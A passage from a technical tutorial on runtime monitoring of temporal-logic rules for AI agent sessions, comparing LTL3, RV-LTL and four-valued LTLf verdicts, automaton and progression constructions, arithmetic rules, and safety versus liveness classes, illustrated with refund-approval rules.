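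The construction uses the *definitive prefixes* of a set S of traces. A finite trace is a definitive prefix of S if all its infinite continuations are in S, and an infinite trace is a definitive prefix of S if it is in S. The main rules below use D(S) for the set of definitive prefixes of S.

| Formula | Traces that establish it | Traces that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | F(φ) | T(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | T(φ) ∩ T(ψ) | D(F(φ) ∪ F(ψ)) |
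| X φ | traces whose remainder after the first step is in T(φ) | traces whose remainder after the first step is in F(φ) |

The rule for U repeats the construction for X, one step at a time. The frozen account shows why the refutation of a conjunction needs D. The prefix approve, refund, freeze refutes neither R2 nor the freeze rule, so it is not in the plain union. But every infinite continuation of it is in the union, because the trace refutes the freeze rule if a confirmation follows and R2 if none ever does. D therefore adds the prefix to the set, and the conjunction gets the verdict false, as anticipation requires.

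This definition doesn't change any LTL3 verdict. *Definitive Set Semantics for LTL3* (2024) proves that the pairs of sets correspond exactly to the sets of infinite traces that ordinary LTL formulas describe. Amjad and colleagues conclude that LTL3 is a more detailed presentation of LTL and not a separate logic. They also use the definition to justify progression, a common way of computing verdicts by rewriting the formula after each step. Their proofs are written in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can check.

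### RV-LTL

Rules like R2 are common in practice, and a monitor that outputs "inconclusive" at every step is of little use for them. Bauer and colleagues therefore split that verdict in two. They start from a rule of the same form as R2, G(request → F answer). If the agent has answered every request so far, only a future request could lead to a violation, so the verdict should lean towards true. If a request is still waiting, the trace needs a further event to satisfy the rule, so the verdict should lean towards false.

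FLTL, which agrees with LTLf on non-empty traces, already makes this distinction, but it does not show which of its verdicts are final. The four-valued logic RV-LTL (Runtime Verification LTL) takes the final verdicts from LTL3 and the rest from FLTL. The verdict on a non-empty prefix u is

- true, if [u ⊨ φ]₃ is true;
- false, if [u ⊨ φ]₃ is false;
- presumably true, if [u ⊨ φ]₃ is inconclusive and FLTL makes φ true on u;
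- presumably false, if [u ⊨ φ]₃ is inconclusive and FLTL makes φ false on u.

Negation swaps true with false and presumably true with presumably false. This fixes what the 2008 paper regards as the defect of LTL3, that R2 and its negation both receive the verdict "inconclusive". (The 2007 version identified the defect as the lack of separate strong and weak nexts. The wording of both requirements changed between the two versions, so the list is partly a matter of judgement.) RV-LTL also distinguishes U from W. Before any approval or refund, R1 is presumably true, but the version with U is presumably false because the required approval is still missing.

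The tradeoff is that some LTL equivalences do not hold in RV-LTL. On T2, G(log → ¬X refund) is presumably true and G(log → X ¬refund) is presumably false, so the choice between these two LTL-equivalent formulas again affects the verdict, but only when the verdict is not final.

"Presumably" is misleading in these verdicts because the definition does not take into account what the agent is likely to do. Straight after a refund, R2 is presumably false even if the agent has confirmed each of its last thousand refunds. In a related objection, Amjad and colleagues consider it ad hoc to apply FLTL, a logic of completed traces, to a trace that has not finished. Their example is a light that should be on infinitely often (GF on). If the light flashes steadily, the verdict alternates between presumably true and presumably false, depending only on when the observer last looked.

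The objection is sound for GF on, but it is weaker for R2, where the verdict depends on whether a refund is still waiting for its confirmation. Amjad and colleagues also state that a safety property, a rule whose every violation shows in some finite prefix, can never be presumably false, so LTL3 would be enough for such rules. R3 is a counterexample, because it is a safety property but is presumably false on T3, where the log entry is still missing. Instead of RV-LTL, they suggest splitting a formula into parts that LTL3 can decide and parts that it can't, and combining the answers, but they leave this to future work.

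### The four verdicts for LTLf

If the trace is certain to end, applying a logic of completed traces to a prefix is no longer ad hoc. The result is exactly the verdict that the session would receive if it stopped now. It then makes sense to consider only finite continuations as well. De Giacomo and colleagues define four verdicts on this basis in their 2022 article, as do Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, who list agentic systems among the uses. Let u be the prefix, v any finite continuation, and ⊨ satisfaction under LTLf. The formula φ is

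- *permanently satisfied* if u ⊨ φ, and uv ⊨ φ for every v;
- *currently satisfied* if u ⊨ φ, but uv ⊭ φ for some v;
- *currently violated* if u ⊭ φ, but uv ⊨ φ for some v;
- *permanently violated* if u ⊭ φ, and uv ⊭ φ for every v.

Exactly one of these holds after each prefix. The definition uses only one notion of satisfaction, whereas RV-LTL combines a logic of infinite traces with a logic of finite ones.

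In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a variable x must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 1, the rule is currently violated, since x has not yet reached 2. After 0, 1 and 2, it is currently satisfied, though x might fail to rise later. After 0 and 3, it is permanently violated. Each requirement could still be met on its own, but x can't return to 2 if it must keep rising.

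The next table gives the verdicts on the three refund rules after each step of T1, and on T4.

| Steps read | R1, LTL3 | R1, four-valued | R2, LTL3 | R2, four-valued | R3, LTL3 | R3, four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| approve, refund (T3) | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently violated | inconclusive | currently violated |
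| approve, refund, log (T2) | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently violated | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| approve, refund, log, confirm (T1) | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| refund (T4) | false | permanently violated | inconclusive | currently violated | inconclusive | currently violated |

The four-valued columns are also correct for RV-LTL if one reads "currently satisfied" as "presumably true" and "currently violated" as "presumably false". In these cases the verdicts are the same whether the continuations are finite or infinite.

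The LTL3 columns for R2 and R3 contain no information about the session. The four-valued columns show which action is missing and when the agent supplies it. R3 recovers at the log entry and R2 at the confirmation. R1 is permanently satisfied from the first step of T1, so its monitor could stop there. A rule that is permanently satisfied so early is worth rereading. The stricter form, written with Xw, requires a new approval for each refund. It is only currently satisfied after the first approval, because the agent could still pay two refunds on that approval.

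Before the first step, all three rules are currently satisfied under LTLf with empty traces, while F approve is currently violated because nobody has approved anything. RV-LTL has no verdict at this point for formulas that are still open, because FLTL does not cover the empty trace. Bauer and colleagues have their monitor output "presumably true" by convention, even for F approve.

De Giacomo and colleagues note that a verdict becomes final either when the steps so far leave no alternative or when the session ends. If the agent stops after T2, for instance, the violation of R2 is final. The monitor therefore needs a signal that the session is over, either from an event such as the closing call to `done` or from the software that runs the agent.

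### Infinite and finite continuations

The agreement in the table does not hold for every formula. G X true holds on every infinite trace and on no non-empty finite one, so it is permanently satisfied from the start with infinite continuations and permanently violated from the first step with finite ones. F last gets the opposite verdict in each case.

The choice between X and Xw can matter more than it does in R3, as the same formula shows. Both versions of R3 are permanently violated once a refund is directly followed by something other than a log entry. Neither version is ever permanently satisfied, because the agent could always pay another refund and skip the log entry. They differ only when the latest step is a refund and the agent has not yet broken the rule. In that case, the version with X is currently violated, as on T3, and the version with Xw is currently satisfied.

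With infinite continuations, replacing X by Xw never changes a final verdict, because the two operators mean the same on infinite traces. Bauer and colleagues use this in their 2007 definition of RV-LTL, where they replace every Xw by X before consulting LTL3 and keep the difference only for FLTL. With finite continuations, replacing X by Xw can change the verdict. For example, it turns G X true, which is permanently violated from the first step, into G Xw true, which is permanently satisfied because it holds on every finite trace.

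A specifier could make this mistake with a quite ordinary rule. Suppose a session that has entered read-only mode must stay in it:

G(readonly → X readonly)

With finite continuations, this rule is permanently violated at the first read-only step, because each read-only step then needs another one after it and a finite session has a last step. With infinite continuations, the rule stays open as long as the mode does not change. Using Xw gives the intended rule for a finite session, which is currently satisfied until the agent leaves read-only mode and permanently violated from then on.

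Formulas without X can also get different verdicts under finite and infinite continuations. No finite trace satisfies the earlier rule about tool calls and progress reports, so with finite continuations it is permanently violated before the agent has done anything, and the specifier can see that the rule is faulty. With infinite continuations, the verdict stays inconclusive under LTL3 and presumably false under RV-LTL as long as calls and reports occur in separate steps. An operator might then wait for the agent to satisfy the rule, which is impossible in a finite session.

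A team can still use an existing LTL3 monitor on finite sessions if its rules are insensitive to infiniteness, meaning that padding a finished trace with an end event does not change their truth value. If the monitor outputs false, no infinite continuation satisfies the rule, including any finite continuation followed by padding. Because the rule is insensitive, no finite continuation satisfies it either. The same argument works for true, so final LTL3 verdicts on insensitive rules, including R1, R2 and R3 with X, are correct for finite sessions. However, the monitor may give a final verdict late or not at all. For example, the rule about calls and reports is also insensitive, but LTL3 misses a violation of it that is already permanent.

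### Which continuations an agent can have

If an agent session must end, whether through a call to `done`, a step limit or a timeout, it is reasonable to consider only finite continuations of its trace. De Giacomo and colleagues make the same assumption for business processes, where each case is expected to reach one of several end states. Under this assumption, the monitor can use LTLf throughout, and its current verdict becomes final if the session stops.

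Infinite continuations fit a service that runs indefinitely, such as an agent that watches a company's servers and has no final task. Dong, Leucker and Schallhart write in *Impartial Anticipation in Runtime-Verification* that online monitoring often concerns a system that, at least ideally, never terminates. For such a service, GF log ("the agent keeps logging") is a sensible requirement, but its LTLf meaning, that the last step is a log entry, is irrelevant. A company may need to assume finite continuations for each customer's session and infinite ones for the service that starts the sessions.

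Both assumptions allow continuations that a particular agent could never produce. Leucker, in *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, describes a predictive semantics that considers only the infinite continuations a model of the program permits. The model must be an over-approximation, meaning it includes everything the program can do and possibly more. If it left out a real behaviour, a "final" verdict could be wrong. The semantics has an additional output for a prefix that does not fit the model, which shows that the model is wrong.

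The same restriction works for finite continuations, and even a crude model of an agent can help. Suppose the refund agent may take at most three steps, with one action in each. After approve and refund, one step remains. R3 requires that step to be a log entry and R2 requires it to be a confirmation, so the two rules together are already permanently violated. A monitor without the step limit would report them as currently violated, because it would allow for continuations in which the agent does both.

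## How is a formula turned into a monitor?

Which of the four verdicts applies to a prefix depends on all its finite continuations, and there are infinitely many. A program can still compute the verdict, because an LTLf formula divides prefixes into finitely many groups, and any given continuation has the same effect on every prefix in a group. For R1 ∧ R2, a prefix with an approval and ten confirmed refunds is in the same group as one with only an approval. The monitor only has to track which group the current prefix is in. It can compute all the groups in advance and store them as an automaton, or it can use progression, which rewrites the formula after each step.

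### The automaton for R1 ∧ R2

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each state and possible step. Some of its states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if the last step leaves it in one of these. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the finite traces satisfying the formula. The DFA for R1 ∧ R2 needs four states, and A is the initial one.

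| State | Accepting | After approve | After refund | After confirm | After any other action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: awaiting approval | yes | B | D | A | A | currently satisfied |
| B: approved, nothing pending | yes | B | C | B | B | currently satisfied |
| C: approved, confirmation pending | no | C | C | B | C | currently violated |
| D: permanently violated | no | D | D | D | D | permanently violated |

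An accepting state is permanently satisfied if it leads only to accepting states, and currently satisfied otherwise. A non-accepting state is permanently violated if it leads only to non-accepting states, and currently violated otherwise. A and B are accepting but only currently satisfied, because a refund takes the automaton from A to D and from B to C, which are both non-accepting. C is currently violated because a confirmation leads back to B. D is permanently violated because nothing leads out of it.

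T1 takes the automaton from A through B, C, C and B, so the monitor outputs currently satisfied, currently violated twice, and currently satisfied again. T4 takes it straight to D. A and B have the same verdict but must stay separate because a refund is a violation in A and allowed in B. Each step takes one table lookup, however long the session has lasted. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the table also shows which actions the rules currently forbid, namely those that lead to a permanently violated state. In A, the only such action is a refund.

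De Giacomo and colleagues call the result a coloured automaton, with one colour for each verdict. Earlier work on business processes had used the technique without proving it correct. To prove it, they built four automata, each accepting the prefixes with one of the four verdicts. They showed that all four have the same states and transitions, and that each state is accepting in exactly one of them. A single automaton with four colours can therefore replace all four.

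To build the DFA, a program unfolds the temporal operators one step at a time. This produces a nondeterministic automaton, in which each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The automaton may have several possible next states, because a formula such as F confirm can come true now or later. It accepts a trace if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. The program then converts it into a DFA, in which each state represents the set of all states the nondeterministic automaton could have reached so far.

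If one step can contain several actions, the table needs a column for every set of propositions, so four propositions need sixteen columns. A step with both approve and refund takes the automaton from A to C, which is the loophole for parallel calls described earlier.

A company could also build one automaton per rule and run them side by side, but their separate verdicts would not reveal conflicts such as the one between R2 and the freeze rule. To detect these, the program has to treat each pair of states as one state and compute a verdict for it. After approve, refund, freeze, no sequence of steps takes both automata to accepting states at once, so the pair is permanently violated. De Giacomo and colleagues run a monitor for each rule, to show which rule a problem concerns, and another for the conjunction of the rules, to detect such conflicts immediately.

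### The construction for LTL3

LTL3 considers infinite continuations, so Bauer and colleagues start from Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept a trace if they can pass through accepting states infinitely often. The method builds one Büchi automaton for the formula φ and another for ¬φ. For each state in either automaton, it checks whether the automaton would accept at least one infinite trace from there. It then makes the states that pass this check the only accepting states, and treats each automaton as one that reads finite traces.

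The automaton for φ now accepts a prefix exactly when some infinite continuation satisfies φ, and the one for ¬φ accepts it exactly when some infinite continuation violates φ. The verdict is false if the first rejects the prefix, true if the second rejects it, and inconclusive if both accept it. The last stage makes both automata deterministic, combines them into one machine, and merges states that give the same verdicts for every continuation.

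For R1 ∧ R2, this machine has three states instead of four. B and C merge, because LTL3 is always inconclusive about R2.

### How large the automaton can become

In the worst case, the size of the DFA is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One can see the cause in a rule that the last action of a session must concern an approved order. Suppose each step gives an order number in binary, through propositions b₁ to bₙ. The rule is

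F(approve ∧ (b₁ ↔ F(last ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (bₙ ↔ F(last ∧ bₙ)))

where ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. The formula requires an approval whose order number agrees, bit by bit, with the number at the last step. Its length grows in proportion to n, but n bits give 2ⁿ order numbers. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which approval will matter and store only that number, so for n = 5 it needs just 34 states. A deterministic automaton can't guess, and must store the set of all orders approved so far. There are 2³² such sets for n = 5, so the DFA has more than four billion states.

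For some formulas, even the smallest DFA is this large, so a better construction would not help. Bauer and colleagues cite a similar lower bound for LTL3 monitors. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that, in practice, merging equivalent states often makes the DFA about as small as the nondeterministic automaton. The four-state DFA for R1 ∧ R2 is an example.

A monitor can also avoid the second exponential blowup by keeping the nondeterministic automaton and tracking the set of states it could be in, as Bauer and colleagues do in their implementation. In the example, this set takes 34 bits of memory. The program must still build the nondeterministic automaton first, and that automaton can be exponentially large.

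Tracking sets of states also helps when it is unclear which propositions are true. *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, by Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, describes a monitor that follows every interpretation the observation allows. Suppose the monitor for R1 ∧ R2 is in A, and it is unclear whether a manager's message counts as an approval. The monitor then keeps both A and B, and if a refund follows, it moves to D and C. It should report a permanent violation only when D is the only state left. In the paper's own small test on random traces of 1,000 steps, each step took an average of 1.8 milliseconds with complete information and 5.6 milliseconds when one of the two inputs was unknown throughout. An agent's tool call usually takes much longer than either.

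### Progression

Progression rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and it needs no automaton. The technique comes from planning research, and Winkler and colleagues adapt it to the four verdicts by adding a marker for the last step.

Their rules assume that negation appears only directly in front of atomic propositions, so R2 becomes G(¬refund ∨ F confirm). Moving a negation inwards past U turns the U into another operator, release, written R (unrelated to the R in names like R2). φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or until the end of the trace if φ never holds. In the table, φ⁺ is the result of progressing φ through the current step.

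| Formula | Result if the step is not the last | Result if the step is the last |
|---|---|---|
| p | true if p holds at the step, otherwise false | the same |
| ¬p | false if p holds at the step, otherwise true | the same |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ⁺ ∧ ψ⁺ | φ⁺ ∧ ψ⁺ |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ⁺ ∨ ψ⁺ | φ⁺ ∨ ψ⁺ |
| X φ | φ | false |
| Xw φ | φ | true |
| φ U ψ | ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ⁺ |
| φ R ψ | ψ⁺ ∧ (φ⁺ ∨ (φ R ψ)) | ψ⁺ |
| F φ | φ⁺ ∨ F φ | φ⁺ |
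| G φ | φ⁺ ∧ G φ | φ⁺ |

The rule for release follows from its definition. φ R ψ holds at a position if ψ holds there and at least one of three conditions is met: φ also holds there, the position is the last, or φ R ψ holds at the next position. Before the last step, the rule therefore gives ψ⁺ ∧ (φ⁺ ∨ (φ R ψ)). At the last step, the second condition is always met, so the rule gives ψ⁺. Winkler and colleagues define release the same way, but their progression rule appears to have φ and ψ swapped. Since G φ is short for false R φ, the swapped rule would turn every G formula into false after one step. Their worked example agrees with the rule given here.

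The monitor progresses the formula twice at each step. With the marker, the result is true or false, which shows whether the session would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. Without the marker, the result is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. R2 develops as follows on T1.

| Step | Result if the trace ends here | Formula for the rest of the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | true | R2 | currently satisfied |
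| refund | false | F confirm ∧ R2 | currently violated |
| log | false | F confirm ∧ R2 | currently violated |
| confirm | true | R2 | currently satisfied |

At the refund, ¬refund becomes false, so the formula inside G reduces to F confirm. The rule for G then adds R2 itself, because R2 also applies to later refunds. F confirm is the pending obligation. It stays in the formula through the log entry, then becomes true at the confirmation and drops out.

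Progressing R1 ∧ R2 in the same way can produce only four formulas: R1 ∧ R2, R2, F confirm ∧ R2, and false. They correspond to the DFA's states A, B, C and D. Progression thus visits the same states as the DFA but constructs only those that the current session reaches.

The correspondence depends on simplifying the formulas. After three unconfirmed refunds, the rules produce F confirm three times, and the formula keeps growing unless the program removes the duplicates. In the worst case, its length doubles at each step. With suitable simplification, there are only finitely many possible formulas, although their number can be doubly exponential, like the number of states in the DFA.

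### Why simplification is not enough

The last column of the table for T1 still needs a justification. When a prefix violates R2, the rule is currently violated rather than permanently violated only if some continuation can repair the violation. The monitor must therefore check whether any trace satisfies the remaining formula, which is the satisfiability problem. If none does, the violation is permanent. When the prefix satisfies the rule, the monitor instead checks the negation of the remaining formula. If no trace satisfies the negation, no continuation can break the rule, so it is permanently satisfied.

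Some progression monitors omit these checks and wait until the formula simplifies to true or false. In the session with the frozen account, the formula after the freeze contains

F confirm ∧ G ¬confirm

along with the two original rules. No trace satisfies both parts, but simplifying the logical connectives does not reveal this, because neither part is false by itself. Further steps without a confirmation leave the formula as it is. A monitor without satisfiability checks therefore reports the permanent violation only when the agent sends a confirmation or the session ends, which could be many steps later. With the check, the monitor reports it at the freeze.

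Kallwies and colleagues give an even simpler example, XX false. No trace satisfies it, but a monitor that only rewrites the formula needs two steps to reach false. Such delays also depend on how the rule is written, whereas an anticipatory monitor gives equivalent formulas the same verdicts at the same steps.

However, the monitor may have to solve a new instance of this PSPACE-complete problem after every step. Since formulas tend to recur, it can save and reuse earlier answers. It can also stop checking once a verdict is permanent. For rules such as R1, where every violation is permanent, one of the two checks is unnecessary from the start.

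### Automata and progression compared

Winkler and colleagues tested the two methods on two sets of large formulas. The first set had 1,744 formulas from a 2025 competition for programs that synthesise systems from specifications. They monitored each formula on up to three traces of 500 steps, which gave 4,471 pairs of a formula and a trace. For the second set, they used a program to extract Declare rules from public logs of business processes, then monitored the conjunction of each log's rules on 100 of its traces, which gave 3,637 pairs. Each method had 180 seconds per pair.

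Two existing tools, Lydia and Spot, built the automata. The experiments also included a combined monitor that starts with progression while a second thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton when it is ready. All methods gave the same verdicts whenever they finished. The table shows the results for the business processes, with times for successful runs only.

| Method | Pairs solved, of 3,637 | Median time (seconds) | Mean time (seconds) |
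|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, built with Lydia | 2,621 (72%) | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Automaton, built with Spot | 2,621 (72%) | 0.01 | 2.11 |
| Progression | 3,535 (97%) | 0.19 | 2.71 |
| Combined | 3,577 (98%) | 0.11 | 4.42 |

Over both sets, progression solved 18% more pairs than the automaton method, and the combined monitor solved about 30% more. On pairs that both basic methods solved, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Progression and the combined monitor had higher mean times partly because their averages include harder problems that only they solved.

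Neither basic method was consistently better. On the competition formulas, progression solved 3,710 pairs, including 966 that the automaton method with Lydia could not solve. The automaton method solved at least 750 that progression did not. When the automaton method failed, it was nearly always while building the automaton, before reading any of the trace. When progression failed on a pair that the automaton method solved, the final verdict was always permanent. Winkler and colleagues attribute this to their satisfiability solver, for which proving that no satisfying trace exists is harder than finding one.

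The time limit covered construction as well as monitoring, and construction took more than 90% of the automaton method's time. A company that applies the same rules to every session needs to build the automaton only once, so the comparison understates the method's advantage in that setting. The formulas were also far larger than a typical handful of agent rules, averaging about 2,000 in size for the business processes and 5,000 for the competition. The paper found progression preferable above a size of about 1,000. For three rules like R1 to R3, an automaton is the obvious choice. Progression suits a long rulebook, or rules that change from one session to the next. Alamdari and colleagues monitor LLM agents with TRAC, which uses progression.

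### Evaluating the trace directly

For some rules, a monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the steps so far, without an automaton or satisfiability checks. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which this works. The evaluation takes time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula.

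The monitor finds violations of R1 by evaluating the negation of R1, ¬approve U (refund ∧ ¬approve). In effect, it uses the strong view of truncated traces, under which a formula counts as true only if the observed steps establish it. The negation is true on T4, so the monitor outputs "false". On a trace without a refund or an approval, the negation is not true, so the monitor outputs "inconclusive". This finds every violation of R1 at the earliest possible step, because a bad prefix of R1 always contains the offending refund.

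The method can fail when part of a formula is a tautology over infinite traces but not over finite ones. For example, F(refund ∧ (X log ∨ X ¬log)) is equivalent to F refund over infinite traces, since the next action either is a log entry or is not. Directly after a refund, every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, so an anticipatory monitor gives true. But the trace has no next step yet, so neither X log nor X ¬log is true at the refund, and direct evaluation gives "inconclusive".

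Brunello and colleagues show that such failures cannot occur over finite traces if a rule consists of G or F followed by a formula only about the past. R1 can be written this way, as G(refund → O approve), where O ("once") means at this step or an earlier one. Every LTLf rule whose violations all show in a bad prefix can be written in the G form, and every rule whose satisfaction always shows in a good prefix can be written in the F form. The time bound then applies to the rewritten formula, which may be longer than the original. Formulas about the past also have smaller automata, at most singly exponential in size. For R1, the monitor only has to store one bit between steps, which records whether an approval has occurred.

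Over infinite traces, formulas of this kind can still be unsuitable for the method, so anyone using it must first check the formula. Brunello and colleagues give an algorithm for this check that needs only polynomial space, whereas the known method for arbitrary LTL formulas can need exponential space. They prove their results but do not measure speed. The results also do not help with R2, which has neither good nor bad prefixes.

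### Rules with numbers and data

So far each proposition has been a yes-or-no fact. This is enough for a rule that no single refund may exceed $500, because a program can compare the amount with the limit before the monitor reads the step. Rules that compare numbers from different steps are harder.

Felli, Montali and colleagues, in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, replace atomic propositions with linear equations and inequalities over a fixed set of variables. A prime refers to the value at the next step. Suppose *total* is the amount refunded so far, and the company requires it to be at most $500 when the session ends. Since refunds are irreversible, the total never falls:

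F(last ∧ total ≤ 500) ∧ G(total′ ≥ total)

When the total reaches 520, the violation is permanent. The coloured automaton does not detect this, because it treats "the total is at most 500" and "the total has not fallen" as separate facts. It therefore allows a next step at which both are true, although no such step can follow a total of 520. The verdict depends on the variable's current value as well as the automaton's state. Felli and colleagues add a constraint graph, which follows the automaton's paths and computes the values from which an accepting state can still be reached. In this example, the total must be at most 500.

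Progression needs less machinery. It substitutes the current value into the formula, so when total is 520, total′ ≥ total becomes total ≥ 520 for the next step. A satisfiability solver that handles arithmetic then finds that the remaining formula has no solution.

No program can monitor every arithmetic formula correctly. Felli and colleagues use machines with two counters to prove that the monitoring problem is undecidable. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it reaches a given state. Arithmetic formulas can describe the runs of these machines, so it is also undecidable whether an arithmetic formula is satisfiable. For any such formula ψ, a one-step trace violates X ψ because it has no next step. The violation is current if some continuation satisfies ψ, and permanent otherwise. A monitor that always gave the correct verdict would therefore decide whether any such ψ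 is satisfiable, which is impossible.

Monitoring remains decidable for many useful rules. This is always so if the formula never compares values from different steps, or if it compares variables only with each other and with constants, as in the example. It is also so if each value depends on a bounded number of earlier ones. A formula that does the addition itself, with total′ = total + amount′, is not guaranteed to be decidable, because the total depends on every refund since the start. It is safer to let ordinary software add up the refunds and pass the result to the monitor.

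Winkler and colleagues also compared the methods on arithmetic rules, using 36 pairs from the literature. Progression solved 32, their own faster version of the constraint-graph method solved 19, and the original tool solved 10. Progression solved every pair the other two did, and took 28% of the constraint-graph method's time on pairs that both solved. The sample is small, with 18 problems each run once with integers and once with real numbers, but the gap is much wider than for rules without arithmetic.

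Numbers are not the only data that matter. A company may want a separate confirmation for each order, which requires a formula that ranges over all orders x:

∀x G(refund(x) → F confirm(x))

For a rule of this form, a monitor can create a copy of the automaton for R2 whenever a new order number appears, and send each copy only the steps that concern its order. Memory use grows with the number of orders. This method doesn't work for rules that relate different orders or customers, such as a rule that no two customers may receive refunds to the same bank account.

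First-order temporal logics can express such rules, but with weaker guarantees about verdicts. Felli and colleagues note that monitoring for metric first-order temporal logic, which the tool MonPoly uses, anticipates the future only to a limited extent. Another tool, MarQ, does anticipate the future and handles both relations and arithmetic, but it is not guaranteed to always determine the verdict. Researchers have applied MonPoly to recorded sessions of LLM agents.

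## Which rules can be broken during a session, and which only at its end?

In the automaton for R1 ∧ R2, an unapproved refund leads to state D, which no later action can leave. A missing confirmation leads to state C, which the agent can still leave until the session ends. Leslie Lamport named these two kinds of requirement in 1977. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The kind of property a rule expresses determines whether a monitor can ever report a final violation while the agent is still working.

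### Safety and liveness on infinite traces

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned Lamport's description into definitions that are now standard. They treat a property as the set of infinite traces that comply with it. If an execution terminates, they make it infinite by repeating its final state.

- P is a *safety property* if every infinite trace outside P has a bad prefix, which is a finite prefix with no infinite continuation in P.
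- P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has an infinite continuation in P, so that P has no bad prefixes at all.

The "bad thing" of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. R1 is a safety property because the bad prefix is complete as soon as the agent pays the unapproved refund. R2 is a liveness property because, whatever the agent has done so far, it could still satisfy the rule by confirming now and never paying another refund.

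Alpern and Schneider considered stricter definitions of liveness, including one that requires every compliant trace to remain compliant when appended to any prefix. R2 does not meet this definition, because a trace without refunds or confirmations complies by itself but not after an unconfirmed refund. Alpern and Schneider rejected the definition because it excludes requirements of the same form as R2, such as the guarantee that every request for service eventually succeeds.

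Work on agents sometimes uses "safety" more loosely. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property of a plan as any temporal-logic formula about its actions and states, so R2 would count as one.

A property is *co-safe* if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, or equivalently if its negation is a safety property. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) explains that a finite prefix is enough to prove that a trace violates a safety formula or satisfies a co-safe one. F approve is co-safe because the first approval satisfies it, whatever follows. It is also a liveness property, since an approval could still follow any prefix. Only the property that contains every trace is both a safety and a liveness property, because violating a safety property requires a bad prefix and a liveness property has none.

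Many rules belong to neither class. ¬refund U approve, the version of R1 that insists on an approval, has bad prefixes, so it is not a liveness property. An agent that writes log entries forever also violates it, but without a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. The formula is equivalent to a conjunction of one rule from each class:

¬refund U approve ≡ (¬refund W approve) ∧ F approve

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result can be proved using only prefixes. For a property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix of P. S is a safety property and contains all of P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. Any trace in both S and L is in P, so P is their intersection. To see that L is a liveness property, take any prefix. If it is not bad for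 P, it has a continuation in P, and so in L. If it is bad, all its continuations are outside S, and so in L.

### The definitions for finite traces

*Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) adapts these definitions to LTLf. A property is now a set of finite traces, possibly including the empty trace, and a bad prefix is one with no finite continuation in the set. The wording barely changes, but a prefix can now be a complete session.

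A property is a safety property exactly if it is *prefix-closed*, meaning that whenever a trace complies, so do all its prefixes. To see why, suppose a trace complies with a safety property but one of its prefixes does not. That prefix contains a bad prefix, so the longer trace also begins with a bad prefix and cannot comply, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if a property is prefix-closed and a trace violates it, no continuation of that trace can comply, so the trace is itself a bad prefix.

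Of the four verdicts, a safety property never receives *currently violated*, because any violation is permanent. Under this definition, Amjad and colleagues are right that safety properties never receive this provisional "false". Each of the other classes likewise excludes one verdict.

| Class on finite traces | Definition | Verdict that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | every violating trace has a bad prefix | currently violated |
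| Liveness | there are no bad prefixes | permanently violated |
| Co-safety | every satisfying trace has a good prefix | currently satisfied |

One can find a rule's class by checking which colours the reachable states of its coloured automaton have. Without the automaton, the test can require a lot of computation. Geatti and colleagues show that deciding whether an LTLf formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete. Their method for liveness needs exponential space, and they leave open whether a better one exists.

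Prefix-closure also means that the empty trace satisfies every satisfiable safety property, so an agent that does nothing complies with any set of compatible safety rules. A company that wants the agent to do some work has to add another kind of rule.

The decomposition theorem still holds, as the automaton for R1 ∧ R2 illustrates. Its accepting states are A and B. Making C, the currently violated state, accepting as well gives the safety property R1, which holds for every trace that has not reached D. Making D accepting instead of C gives the liveness property R1 → R2. A trace that satisfies both R1 and R1 → R2 satisfies R1 ∧ R2.

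Not every way of splitting a rule is useful for monitoring. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible states. Their construction carries over to finite traces. For example, R1 is equivalent to the conjunction of these two rules, since the last action cannot be both a log entry and a confirmation:

R1 ∨ F(last ∧ log)  and  R1 ∨ F(last ∧ confirm)

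On T4, the session that opens with a refund, neither rule is permanently violated, because the agent could satisfy the first by ending with a log entry and the second by ending with a confirmation. Two separate monitors would therefore report no permanent violation before the session ended, even though R1 could no longer be satisfied after the first step.

### How the next operator changes the class of a rule

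On infinite traces, R3 is a safety property because every refund has a next step, and if that step is not a log entry, no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule. Under LTLf, whether R3 is a safety property depends on whether it uses the strong or weak next operator.

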